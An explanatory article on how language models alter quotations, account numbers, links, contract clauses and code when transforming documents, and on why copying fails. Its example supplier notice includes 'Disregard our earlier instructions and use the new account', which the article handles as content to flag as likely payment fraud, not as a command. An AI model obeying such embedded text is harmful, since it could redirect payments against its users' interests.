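# Preserving embedded content verbatim when AI systems transform documents

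## What it means to pass text through unchanged

People ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise reports, translate manuals, correct drafts and restructure files. These are transformation tasks, which turn one version of a document into another. Most documents contain at least one protected span, a stretch of text that must stay exactly the same, such as a quotation, an account number or a line of code. A language model usually writes out the whole new document, including the protected spans, so it can get a character wrong in one of them without the result looking odd.

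A one-page notice from an imaginary supplier contains most of the material that causes trouble:

> Harrow Fittings Ltd, notice to customers
>
> Order number: PO-4471-B8 (40 valves)
>
> Your warehouse manager wrote to us on Monday: "We will recieve the goods on Friday".
>
> Please pay our invoice to GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32. Disregard our earlier instructions and use the new account.
>
> Confirm delivery at `portal.harrow.example/confirm?order=PO-4471-B8&next=%2Finvoices&exp=20261218&sig=a81f0c3e97d2`
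>
> The Supplier shall replace defective valves within 14 days.
>
> To apply the volume discount in your ordering system, use: `discount = 0.05 if qty >= 40 else 0`
>
> Begoña Ruiz, Accounts

Suppose a customer asks a model to tidy this up for the accounts department. Any of the following could come back.

| Item | Plausible output | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "We will receive the goods on Friday" | The quotation marks enclose words the manager did not write, and a search of the mail archive for them finds nothing |
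| Account number | GB82 WEST 1234 5678 7654 32 | The bank rejects the number and the payment goes out late |
| Order number | PO-4417-B8 | The invoice lands on somebody else's order |
| Link | The last character of the `sig` code is missing | The portal refuses the link |
| Contract clause | "The Supplier should replace defective valves" | A duty now reads like a recommendation |
| Code | `qty > 40` | An order for exactly 40 valves loses its discount |
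| Payment sentence | "Please use the account above." | Nobody learns that the older details are void, and a clerk may pay the old account |

These alterations are silent because the system does not report them and the page still looks normal. The account number is the best protected item on the list, because international bank account numbers carry two check digits (here the 82) that expose any single wrong digit. The order number has no such check, so a payment clerk who types in PO-4417-B8 gets a valid record for the wrong goods.

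### Copying bytes and generating tokens

A computer stores text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The misspelled "recieve" takes up seven bytes, one per letter. A program that copies the notice reads those seven numbers and writes the same seven somewhere else, without checking the spelling.

A language model works in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the common method for choosing them, byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a body of text into a new token, and repeats. Given the toy text A B D C A B E C A B, it first merges A with B, and then C with AB. After tens of thousands of merges on real text, most English words are single tokens, while rare strings are split into several. Numbers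 tend to break into chunks of three digits. Such a tokenizer would probably keep "receive" as one token and split "recieve" into several, and it would split the 5698 in the account number into 569 and 8.

The model then generates text one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The system selects one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. In an example from a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the words "So long and thanks for". Once the system appends "all", "the" becomes the most likely next token, at 0.77.

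When a model is asked to repeat a sentence from the notice, the notice is part of the text it predicts from, which usually makes the correct next token by far the most probable. But training also favours ordinary English, so the model may replace "recieve" in the source with the far more common "receive". Repetition in the source can also cause errors. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that leading models failed to copy strings with many repeated stretches. They attribute this to models matching nearby text instead of tracking position.

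A conventional copying program doesn't lose its place, because it uses a loop counter to track which item comes next. A language model has no such counter and must reconstruct its place from the text at every step. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*. They gave eleven openly available models lists of long decimal numbers and asked for Python code containing all of them. About 41% of runs were complete with 100 numbers, but none of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500 numbers was. The strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, was perfect in every run at 100 numbers but never got beyond 271 out of 500. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on output length may explain part of this, and these were not the best models of 2026, so the exact length at which copying failed matters less than the steep drop in complete runs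 as the lists got longer.

Arithmetic explains some of that shape. If a model gets each token wrong with probability ε, and the errors are independent, a passage of T tokens comes out perfect with probability (1 − ε)^T. At an average of one error per 10,000 tokens, which most people would call excellent, a 300-token notice survives intact 97% of the time and a 10,000-token contract 37% of the time. The models that Haque and colleagues tested did worse than this formula predicts, because accuracy on each item also fell as the list grew.

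Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, tested material closer to office work: contract clauses, passages from scientific articles, code snippets, and randomly generated keys. They scored by exact match, which counts an output as correct only if it is identical to the target. Three small models averaged 14% on contracts, 62% on articles, 77% on code and 55% on keys. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, reached 56% on contracts. The contract scores don't measure copying alone, because the task also required finding the requested clauses and placing them in a structured format. Further training on similar examples raised the small models' scores above 90%, which suggests that their errors came more from misjudging where a clause begins and ends or how to format it than from miscopying its text.

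### Four levels of sameness

Exact match needs a decision about what "equal" means, and there are several reasonable ones.

The strictest meaning of "unchanged" is that the bytes are identical. This is the right test for a file that nobody meant to touch, but it also fails on differences no reader can see. For example, the ñ in "Begoña Ruiz" can be stored in two ways that look the same on screen. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character of the world's scripts, has a single number for ñ, which UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, writes as two bytes. Software can also store ñ as a plain n followed by a separate combining tilde, which takes three bytes.

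Normalisation converts two strings to a common form before they are compared. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Unicode Consortium, 2025) defines four such forms. NFC and NFD merge only different encodings of the same character, such as those of ñ. NFKC and NFKD also turn a no-break space into an ordinary space, ¼ into 1/4, and 10⁵ into 105. Because such changes can alter meaning, as the last one does, the Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC and NFKD blindly to arbitrary text. All four forms leave plain unaccented letters and digits unchanged, so "recieve" remains different from "receive", and 5698 from 5678. Curly quotation marks also remain different from straight ones unless a separate rule is added.

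An even looser standard is identical structured content, where the text may differ as long as the data does not. In JSON, a common format for labelled data, `{"order": "PO-4471-B8", "qty": 40}` and `{"qty": 40, "order": "PO-4471-B8"}` hold the same record. The RFC Editor's *RFC 8785* sets out a standard way of writing JSON, with the labels sorted, so that software can give equal data one representation. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) presents a document-editing benchmark whose scoring programs first parse each document into its parts. Its recipe scorer treats 200g and 0.2kg of butter as equal, and marks a change from 200 to 800 grams as serious damage.

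Links have a similar scale. Textuality's *How to Compare Uniform Resource Identifiers* ranks methods for comparing them. The simplest, plain string comparison, takes little computing and is never wrong when it finds a match, but it misses pairs that lead to the same place despite differing in their characters. Methods higher on the scale miss fewer pairs but take more computing. The `%2F` in the notice's link is a coded slash. Under the internet standard that Markus Laire quotes in a discussion of web addresses, upper and lower case are interchangeable in such codes, so `%2f` would work in principle. However, a portal that calculates its `sig` code from the raw characters of the link could still refuse the changed version.

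The loosest level is sameness of meaning. Most readers would agree that "The Supplier shall replace defective valves within two weeks" gives the customer the same thing as the original "within 14 days". Deciding whether two wordings mean the same takes judgement, and automatic judgement is unreliable. When Laban and colleagues compared their parsing-based scores with general-purpose similarity measures, including a language model acting as judge, the general measures accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in the parsing-based scores.

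The word "verbatim" ordinarily means identical character for character, and anyone who wants to allow differences, such as changed line breaks, should say so beforehand. A test can be too strict and flag a harmless difference, such as an invisible tilde, or too loose and miss that "shall" was replaced with "should".

### Edit distance

Edit distance measures how far apart two strings are, which a yes-or-no test can't show. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. This version, the Levenshtein distance, counts each operation as 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "intention" and "execution" are 5 apart.

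For "recieve" and "receive" only the middle letters matter, since "rec" and "ve" match. The calculation fills a grid in which each cell holds the distance between the first few letters of one string and the first few of the other:

| | (nothing) | e | ei |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(nothing)** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **i** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **ie** | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The top row and left column count the letters to insert or delete when one side is empty. Every other cell takes the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1 (a deletion), the cell to the left plus 1 (an insertion), or the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus 0 if the two newest letters match and 1 if they do not. The bottom right cell holds the answer, 2, because two swapped letters count as two edits, even though a typist would call them one slip.

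Edit distance measures how much the text changed but not how much harm the change does. In a recipe, changing 200g to 800g has an edit distance of 1, while rewriting 200g as 0.2kg, which is the same amount, has a distance of 4. In the notice, the wrong digit in the account number and the lost equals sign in the code each have a distance of 1, which is lower than that of the harmless-looking correction in the quotation. The useful threshold for a protected span is therefore usually zero.

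### Four kinds of error

A protected span can go wrong through alteration, omission, invention or misplacement.

Alteration changes part of the span but leaves the span in place. When copying a long random key, one of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested wrote a lowercase p instead of a capital P, though every surrounding character was correct. Omission drops all or part of the span. When asked for a full laboratory procedure from an article, the same model stopped after the first sentence, where the full stop looked like a natural end.

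Invention adds material that the source never contained. If the accounts department wants the notice as a table with a column for the bank's identifier code, and the notice doesn't include the code, a model may fill the cell with eight characters that look like one. Misplacement keeps the text but loses its position or boundaries. In a table of several suppliers, Harrow's correct account number could end up beside another company's name. Misplacement also includes overruns, where a model copies too much. Zhang and colleagues found models copying past the end of the requested passage, so that the quotation included words that were in the source but not in that passage.

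Measurements often don't separate these categories. Haque and colleagues counted a number as preserved if it appeared anywhere in the generated code, which catches alteration and omission but misses a number assigned to the wrong variable. Laban and colleagues counted the elements of each document before and after a pair of edits that should have cancelled out. They attributed any fall in the count to deletion and all remaining damage to corruption, so corruption could include inventions and misplacements as well as alterations. By this measure, the damage was mostly deletion in weaker models and mostly corruption in the strongest. Corruption can be harder to notice, because a wrong digit doesn't shorten the document as a missing paragraph does.

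Readers are poor at catching any of this. A faulty disk or a bad scan tends to produce gibberish, which is easy to notice. A model's mistakes come from the same process as the rest of its text, which favours probable tokens, so a wrong word generally fits the sentence. Text with an omission still reads smoothly, an invented code has the format of a real one, and a misplaced number is still a genuine number. Software is little better at exposing these errors. Haque and colleagues point out that a program with a corrupted constant can run without raising an error. When the original text is random, as in a key or an order number, readers can't tell what would look wrong, and can find the swapped digits in PO-4417-B8 only by going back to the notice.

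## Which material must stay the same in a summary, a translation or an edit

Whether text needs protection depends on the task. A translator replaces nearly every word of a supplier's notice and a proofreader only one or two, but neither should change any digit of the account number in it.

Whether material must stay the same usually depends on what its exact characters are for. A bank's computer matches an account number against its records, so only the exact string works. Readers assume that a particular person chose the words inside quotation marks. An ordinary sentence only has to convey its meaning, and a price only its value, so both can change form. The table applies this principle to the material that most often causes trouble. In the table, "keep" means leaving the text verbatim unless the cell allows changes, and "convert" means changing the form but not the value or the thing referred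 to. "Edit" covers proofreading and reformatting.

| Material | Summary | Translation | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | Drop or keep. A paraphrase is fine without quotation marks | Translate, and tell readers that the wording is a translation | Keep, because the words belong to the speaker |
| Code | Drop or keep whole, because shortened code may not run | Keep, because a computer reads it | Keep, unless the request is about the code |
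| Comments in code | Drop, because they only help people who read the code | Translate, because people read them. Keep the few that software reads | Keep, unless the request covers comments |
| Statutes and contract clauses | Drop or keep. A paraphrase must preserve who owes what, and by when | Convert to the official version if there is one, otherwise translate | Keep, because a changed word can change a duty |
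| Identifiers, such as account and order numbers | Drop or keep whole, because part of a number finds nothing | Keep, because databases match the exact string | Keep, for the same reason |
| Links | Drop or keep whole, because a shortened link usually fails | Keep, because the address is for a computer | Keep, for the same reason |
| Numbers and dates | Keep the value. Rounding is fine if a word like "about" signals it | Convert to the reader's format, because the old one can mislead | Keep the value. Convert the format only on request |
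| Names | Keep, so that readers can identify the person or company | Keep, or convert if the language uses another script or has an established form | Keep, because an unusual spelling may be the right one |
| Markup | Drop, because the summary has its own layout | Keep the tags, and translate the text that readers see | Keep, unless the request is to change the format |
| Errors in the source | Drop if they don't matter, otherwise keep and flag | Keep errors of fact and flag them. Spelling slips disappear | Correct spelling in the author's own prose. Keep and flag errors of fact |

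### Quotations

A summary of the notice can report that the warehouse manager expects the goods on Friday, or leave the manager out. It can't put "The goods will arrive on Friday" in quotation marks, because the manager didn't write that. Broadcasters count altered quotations as a separate kind of error when they audit AI news answers. Cutting words from a quotation can also mislead, even when every remaining word is genuine. If a supplier promises delivery "on Friday if the valves pass inspection" and the summary quotes only "on Friday", the supplier seems to have promised more than it did.

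Translation replaces the speaker's words with the translator's, even in a fair Spanish version of the manager's sentence such as "Recibiremos la mercancía el viernes". Newspapers put quotation marks around translated speech, and readers accept this as long as the article makes clear which language the person used. But if a model translates the Spanish article back into English, it could easily produce "We'll get the merchandise on Friday", which looks like a direct quotation but isn't what the manager wrote. The model should instead find the original English or, if that isn't possible, paraphrase without quotation marks.

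Whether to correct a misspelling inside a quotation depends on who made it. The manager wrote "recieve" in a message, so the mistake is part of the quoted text and a proofreader should leave it alone, perhaps adding "[sic]" to show that the error is in the original. If the manager had said the sentence on the telephone, the misspelling would be Harrow's, and correcting it would not change what the manager said.

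### Legal text

The European Union publishes its regulations in 24 official languages, and all versions have equal legal force. A German translation of a contract that quotes the EU's data protection regulation should therefore take the quoted passage from the official German text. That text uses "Verantwortlicher" for "controller", the party responsible for the data. A model translating from scratch might choose a different word that reads well but has no defined meaning in the regulation.

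Private contracts rarely have an official second version, so the translator has to write one. Many international contracts specify which language prevails if the versions conflict, and the translation should keep that clause and not contradict it.

An edit can damage a quoted contract clause even when it improves the tone. To make a notice friendlier, a model might change "The Supplier shall replace defective valves" to "We'll replace defective valves". The capital letter suggests that the contract defines "Supplier" elsewhere, and "we" breaks the link to that definition. A summary can change more of the wording. "Harrow must replace defective valves within 14 days" keeps the duty, the party who owes it and the deadline, which is enough for a reader who will check the contract before relying on it.

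### Numbers, dates and names

Copying a number exactly can make a translation wrong. A German reader takes 1.500 to mean fifteen hundred, but an English reader takes it to mean one and a half. For this reason, *Do Not Change Me* (Wisniewski, Pokrywka and Rostek, 2025) leaves numbers and dates out of its test of strings that translation should never alter. The test covers email addresses, web addresses, phone numbers, emojis, social media names, IP addresses, international bank account numbers, book numbers, and codes that mix letters and digits.

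Dates are harder because the source may not show which convention it follows. The date 03/04/2026 means 3 April in Britain and March 4 in the United States. Any conversion is a guess unless the translator knows where the document came from. A translator who does know can write the month as a word to make the date clear to later readers.

Changing the writing system can change the digits. For *IRTIQA*, Hashmat, Javed and colleagues (2026) built matching English and Urdu versions of tests for AI agents. In a reading test with numerical answers, they stored each correct answer in both scripts so that a system could write 284 in either set of digits without losing marks. People who checked a sample of the translations rejected any in which a number had changed. Matching the value was enough for those answers, but an order number must keep its original digits because a database looks it up character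 by character.

Amounts of money should stay in their original currency, because converting them changes more than the format. An invoice for £500 is still for £500 when translated into Spanish, and a translator who adds a figure in euros should make clear that it is an estimate.

Names usually stay the same between languages that share an alphabet. Ukrainian writes foreign names in Cyrillic, and Polish often adds case endings to them, so a check for exact matches would reject good translations into either language. A Spanish translation shouldn't change "Harrow Fittings Ltd" to "Harrow Fittings S.L." Both abbreviations denote a limited company, but "S.L." would indicate one formed under Spanish law.

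### Code and markup

The broad rule for technical documents is to translate the text meant for human readers and leave anything a computer has to process unchanged. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025) gave such a rule to a model that translated English training examples into Hindi. They told it to leave code, links, file paths, email addresses, mathematical symbols, technical abbreviations and HTML tags unchanged, along with any examples that would lose their meaning in translation. For example, a sentence explaining that "recieve" is a common misspelling of "receive" would be useless if both words were translated into Hindi.

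Unlike most of the others, that last category needs judgement, because no search pattern can distinguish a sentence that uses a word from one that talks about it. Wisniewski and colleagues chose their nine types partly because they are easy to find with regular expressions, which are search patterns that software can apply automatically.

Structured data mixes both kinds of text, sometimes on one line. In the record `{"status": "shipped", "note": "Leave at the gate"}`, the labels "status" and "note" stay in English because a program looks for them. The note is for a driver, so it needs translating. But "shipped" is probably one of a fixed set of values that the program checks, and translating it could stop the order from showing up in a report. Hashmat and colleagues kept code, file paths, JSON labels, commands and identifiers unchanged in their agent tasks and translated only the language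 addressed to the user.

Comments in code follow the same split. Most are notes for programmers, but in Python `# type: ignore` turns off a check on that line, so translating it would bring the warning back. Some HTML markup, by contrast, must change. When a page is translated from English to Spanish, `lang="en"` should become `lang="es"`, or a screen reader may pronounce the Spanish text with English sounds.

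### Who decides

The requester's instructions come first in deciding what must stay the same. A client can ask a translator to leave a product description in English, or an editor to rewrite a contract clause. But the client's permission doesn't change what a text claims about other people. If a user asks the model to polish a quotation, the model can do so, but it must then remove the quotation marks.

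Writers can also mark text that should stay unchanged. In HTML, they can use the attribute `translate="no"` to tell translation software to skip a piece of text. Harrow could write its order number as `<span translate="no">PO-4471-B8</span>`. However, nothing in a browser forces a language model to follow the attribute, and the attribute is lost if a program converts the page to plain text before the model receives it.

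Professional rules cover some of these cases, but they don't always agree. The Associated Press tells its journalists never to alter quotations, even to correct minor grammatical errors. *The Chicago Manual of Style*, which many book publishers follow, lets authors silently correct an obvious typing error in a modern source. So "recieve" would stay in a news report but might become "receive" in a book. Unless the user or the document makes clear which practice applies, keeping the original is the safer default, because an editor can still correct it later, whereas a silent correction leaves no trace of what the source contained.

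### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

If the user, the document and the profession all leave a question open, the model's training settles it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, says that a model translating, annotating or reformatting a text should not change anything the user or developer didn't ask it to change. In a chat, the model may point out that other changes are needed, but when a program will use the output directly, it should follow the instructions without comment.

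OpenAI illustrates the rule with a short Python function meant to find the smallest number in a list. The function starts from zero and replaces that value only when it finds a smaller number, so for the list 3, 5, 8 it returns 0. The user asks only for type labels, which state what kind of value each variable holds. OpenAI wants the model to add the labels and leave the bug in place, and it counts a repaired version as a violation. In a chat, the model should also describe the bug below the code. The approved answer does make one change the user didn't request, from 0 to 0.0, because the new label declares the variable to be a decimal number. Some requests require small extra changes like this, and in the chat version the model reports this one.

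The rule is a default that users and developers can override, but only explicitly. A model may not rewrite a document just because it looks like a rough draft. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions of the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. Neither entry mentions a change to this rule, but both revisions included small edits that the notes don't itemise.

Anthropic takes a more general approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one a user asked about, it should point them out but need not fix them. So in a chat, both companies broadly want the model to do the requested work and mention any other problems it notices.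 OpenAI is more explicit about what the model should do when there is no one to tell.

Both documents describe how models are intended to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Model Spec prohibited. A user who needs a passage left untouched still has reason to say so in the request.

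### When keeping the text seems wrong

Suppose a user asks a model to "fix all errors" in the supplier notice. The user probably wants the mistakes in Harrow's own writing corrected, and may not have noticed that "recieve", which the request literally covers, is someone else's mistake. The model can correct the rest, leave the quotation unchanged, and add a line explaining why. If the user did want the quotation corrected, that takes a few seconds, but a silent correction could go unnoticed until someone compares the quotation with the manager's message.

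Keeping the text and flagging the problem gives the user a finished document at once, preserves the original wording, and leaves the decision to a person who may know more than the model does. But if every clean document arrives with a list of trivial remarks, people stop reading the list. A warning in a chat window also isn't part of the file, so a colleague who receives only the translation will never see it. For a serious problem, a marked translator's note in the document is better, if the user has agreed to additions.

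Asking first is better when a wrong guess would spread or be hard to undo. If a spreadsheet has 400 delivery dates in the form 03/04/2026 and no hint of the country, a wrong guess may put hundreds of them off by months. Even if the model notes its assumption, the user has to redo the job, which one question at the start would have prevented. OpenAI tells its models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking and, where feasible, to ask while starting on the work. It also wants them to lean towards asking before a potentially harmful action if the user seems to have made a mistake, such as forgetting a "not".

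A program that sends documents to a model overnight can't answer questions, and an unexpected remark may break it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer wants Python code translated into JavaScript and will accept only valid code in return, but doesn't say where it will run. The model makes a reasonable assumption and states it in a code comment, which the computer ignores. Developers can also ask for a separate field for warnings to keep them out of the translated text.

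#### Private data

In another example from OpenAI, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet with names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI treats a refusal as a violation. It reasons that the user already has the information, so converting it adds little risk. The model may use only what is in the file and must not fill in missing details.

The argument for keeping personal details is weaker when the output has a wider audience than the source. A summary of a staff file for a public website should leave out home addresses, which it can do without misrepresenting anything. A translation or spreadsheet that silently omits the phone numbers is incomplete. If the numbers seem out of place, the model should flag them and let the user decide. Masking some digits without a note is worse than keeping or removing the numbers, because the result may look like an error in the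 source.

#### Dangerous mistakes

A medicine leaflet might tell patients to take ten tablets a day when the manufacturer meant one. If a model translates the sentence faithfully without comment, it passes on a dangerous instruction. But if it quietly changes ten to one, it may be wrong about the medicine, and even if it is right, the original leaflet stays in use with the error. Keeping the number and attaching a prominent warning gives the manufacturer a chance to correct both versions. If the next step is to send the leaflet to a printer, the model should stop and ask first.

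OpenAI doesn't settle whether a model should add a warning when no person is there to read it. Its rule for programmatic output excludes comments, but a higher-ranking rule requires models to try to prevent imminent harm in the real world. The examples under that rule involve emergencies such as a gas leak or unstable scaffolding, so it's unclear whether the rule covers a leaflet. A model shouldn't stay silent about a possible overdose just to keep the output tidy. The guidance is clearer for texts meant to cause harm. A model may translate some dangerous material that the user supplies, but it must not correct mistakes in it, because that would make the instructions more useful.

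### The supplier notice

The notice contains almost every kind of material in the table. Harrow's customer might want a summary for the accounts department, a Spanish translation for a branch in Madrid, or a proofread copy.

| Item | Summary for accounts | Spanish translation | Proofread copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's quotation | Drop, because it doesn't affect the payment | "Recibiremos la mercancía el viernes", with a note that the original is in English | Keep "recieve" |
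| Account and order numbers | Keep both in full | Keep | Keep |
| Confirmation link | Drop, unless accounts confirms deliveries | Keep every character | Keep every character |
| Replacement clause | Drop, or state the duty and the 14 days | "El Proveedor deberá sustituir las válvulas defectuosas en un plazo de 14 días" | Keep "shall" |
| Discount code | Drop, or explain as 5% off for 40 or more | Keep, including the decimal point | Keep `>=` |
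| Begoña Ruiz | Keep as the contact | Keep | Keep the ñ |

The decimal point in `0.05` must stay in the Python code, even though Spanish prose would write 0,05. Python would read the comma as a separator between two values, so the discount would no longer be a number. In the link, `exp=20261218` is part of the address and must also stay the same, although it looks like a date that a translator could localise. A calendar date would be clearer than "Friday" in a summary for people who will read it next week, but the notice is undated, so the model would have to invent one.

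All three versions should keep the sentence about the new bank account, as information for the customer and not as an instruction to the model. They should also flag it, because criminals often impersonate suppliers and announce new bank details. Check digits can expose a miscopied account number, but they can't detect this fraud because the criminal's account is real. A good summary copies the account number exactly and advises the accounts department to call Harrow, on a phone number it already has, before paying.

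## How language models copy text and why they make mistakes

A language model copies a passage by referring back to it while writing, using small components called attention heads. These heads pick out earlier tokens and carry information from them to where the next token will go. A large model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads.

One kind of attention head, the induction head, does the simplest sort of copying. Suppose the model has just written "valves", and the source contains "valves within". An induction head attends to that "within" and makes it more probable as the next token. It can find "within" because a head in an earlier layer has added to each token's internal record a note of the token before it, so the record for "within" includes "valves". The induction head searches for a record whose note matches the latest token. The measurements of ordinary models in *Copy-Paste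 Language Models* are useful here, although the paper doesn't depend on these heads alone.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters with a design that has a separate copying component. The ordinary models, which had 13 to 15 induction heads, copied random sequences less accurately as the distance between the original and the copy grew, even at distances within their training range.

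### Matching the surrounding text

Suppose Harrow delivered 40, 25, 60, 40, 25 and 10 valves over six weeks, and each number is one token. A model that relied only on matching the last two numbers would copy the list like this:

| Written so far | Where the last two numbers occur in the source | Next number |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 25 | Twice, followed by 60 and by 10 | 60 or 10 |
| 40, 25, 60 | Once, followed by 40 | 40 |
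| 40, 25, 60, 40 | Once, followed by 25 | 25 |
| 40, 25, 60, 40, 25 | Twice, followed by 60 and by 10 | 60 or 10 |

A wrong choice in the top row gives 40, 25, 10, which omits three weeks of deliveries. A wrong choice in the bottom row sends the model back to 60, and it may then repeat the same numbers again. Matching three numbers would prevent the error in the bottom row, because 60, 40, 25 occurs only once. But that would also fail on a longer repeated stretch, and contracts and tables can repeat whole clauses or rows.

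### Copying by position

Copying by position avoids the ambiguity. To write the sixth number, the model would read the sixth number in the source, whatever its neighbours are. This is difficult for a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, because how far back it must look depends on the length of the source. With one separating token, each number sits seven places before its copy if the source has six numbers, and 401 places before it if the source has 400.

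Most leading models encode position with RoPE (rotary position embedding), which rotates the vectors that attention compares so that the result depends on the distance between two tokens. This suits a fixed rule such as "look three tokens back" better than a rule whose distance changes with every document. Wen and colleagues proved that a single-layer transformer with this kind of encoding can't copy every string made from two different symbols, even if no string is longer than five symbols. Two layers are enough in principle, so larger models could copy by position, but training seems to favour another method.

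To study how models copy text, Wen and colleagues trained a small two-layer model to copy and looked at its attention. Some of the attention went to the separators around the source, which help to work out a position, and some followed the induction pattern. When the model copied one string wrongly, its final layer attended to the correct token but also, at regular intervals, to wrong tokens nearby. Wen and colleagues conjecture that leading models use a similar mixture, based on where those models fail, but they didn't look inside any of them.

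### Tests on leading models

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus on two tasks. The first was to copy two-symbol strings, 128 to about 4,000 symbols long. Some strings came from a doubling rule, which takes a string, adds a random symbol and then repeats the string. Others were almost all a's, with an occasional b. The second task was to turn 200 to 500 comma-separated sensor readings into a Python list. The readings came from signals that repeated every two to ten values.

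All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%. In the two-symbol task, each symbol was a single token for the model being tested, so awkward splitting of the text can't explain the errors.

To separate the effect of repetition from that of length, Wen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus on 1,000-letter strings. They made each string by repeating a block of four to ten letters, then flipping each letter with a probability between 2% and 30%. The models copied strings more accurately when more letters were flipped. Flips make each stretch of a string easier to tell apart from the others, although they also make the string harder for a person to remember.

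These strings were chosen to be difficult, and several of the models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning. The results show a weakness but don't give an error rate for ordinary letters or contracts.

In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared how well models copy repetitive and random strings. They gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters, with 50 attempts for each length and type. The models copied random letters almost perfectly. On strings with long runs of the same letter, they sometimes stopped early or ran far past the end. Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters when asked to copy 300 b's. It also returned an empty answer in 69 of 250 attempts at strings made of one repeated letter, but never for a random string.

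When a model copies a string of 300 b's, the only difficulty is stopping at the right point, because the text just before the end looks the same as the text in the middle. Guo and colleagues proved that some simplified transformers must fail at this. In these models, position affects attention only through an adjustment that stops changing beyond a certain distance. The computer also rounds every sum, and eventually one more b adds too little to change the rounded total. From then on the model makes the same prediction after every b, so if it writes the last b correctly, it keeps writing b's past the end.

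The proof doesn't cover RoPE, but small RoPE models that Guo and colleagues trained had similar trouble. When the strings were nearly 2,000 letters long, the models perfectly copied 97% of random strings but only 26% of strings of one repeated letter. The result for repeated letters varied widely between training runs.

Copying errors may have more than one cause. Models asked to repeat a single word can drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) links this drift to attention sinks, a pattern in which the first token of a text receives a disproportionate share of attention.

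### Better ways to encode position

Wen and colleagues propose an encoding called 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row and a column instead of a single position. A line break starts a new row. If the source is on one line and the copy is on the next, each token of the copy goes directly below its original, so the model can find the original by attending to the position directly above, however long the line is.

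The researchers trained language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with each encoding, then trained them further to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table shows how often the largest models perfectly copied strings made up mostly of one symbol.

| Approximate length in tokens | Standard RoPE | 2D-RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 26.8% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 92.0% |
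| 8,000 | 0% | 61.8% |

The new encoding didn't noticeably harm other abilities at this size. The 2D-RoPE model averaged 46.8% on common-sense tests, compared with 45.9% for the standard model. Smaller 2D-RoPE models also beat their standard counterparts at copying, but the 350-million-parameter version reached only 33% at 4,000 tokens.

2D-RoPE loses its advantage when the text has few line breaks. Wen and colleagues also built a version that learns its own rows and columns, which could copy long strings with a different separator. They tested both versions on copies that line up with their sources. In an edited document, one inserted word shifts everything after it on the same line, so the benefit there is less certain.

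Guo and colleagues' models instead track each token's distance from a marker by the remainders when that distance is divided by 5, 7, 11 and 13. The combination of remainders is different for every distance until 5,005, the product of the four divisors, when the pattern starts again. Two-layer models trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters copied 98% of random strings perfectly at lengths between 2,008 and 5,000, but less than 1% at 5,008. Accuracy collapsed at the point where positions become indistinguishable, which is strong evidence that these models were copying by position.

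Guo and colleagues gave their models the correct preceding text when scoring each predicted letter, which is easier than having the models continue from their own mistakes. The models also learned only to copy, so the result doesn't show that the method would suit a general assistant.

### How small errors add up

The earlier formula, (1 − ε)^T, gives the chance of a perfect copy of T tokens when each goes wrong with probability ε. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 5,000, that chance is only about 61%, even though the expected number of errors is just ε × T = 0.5. For 99% of such copies to be perfect, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 500,000 tokens.

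The formula assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, while the context largely determines the rest. If k of the n tokens are key, the probability that all n are correct becomes (1 − ε_key)^k × (1 − ε_non)^(n − k), where ε_key is the error rate for key tokens and ε_non is the rate for the others.

Suppose a 5,000-token document has 100 key tokens, each with an error rate of 0.005, and the model always gets the rest right. The average error rate is still 0.0001, and the chance of a perfect copy is still about 61%. Adding 45,000 easy tokens doesn't change that chance, whereas the single-rate formula would put it below 1%. On this view, the number of difficult tokens matters more than the length. The argument is about text generation in general, so it doesn't establish which tokens are difficult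 to copy. Account numbers are an obvious guess, and the results on repetition suggest that near-identical clauses could be just as risky.

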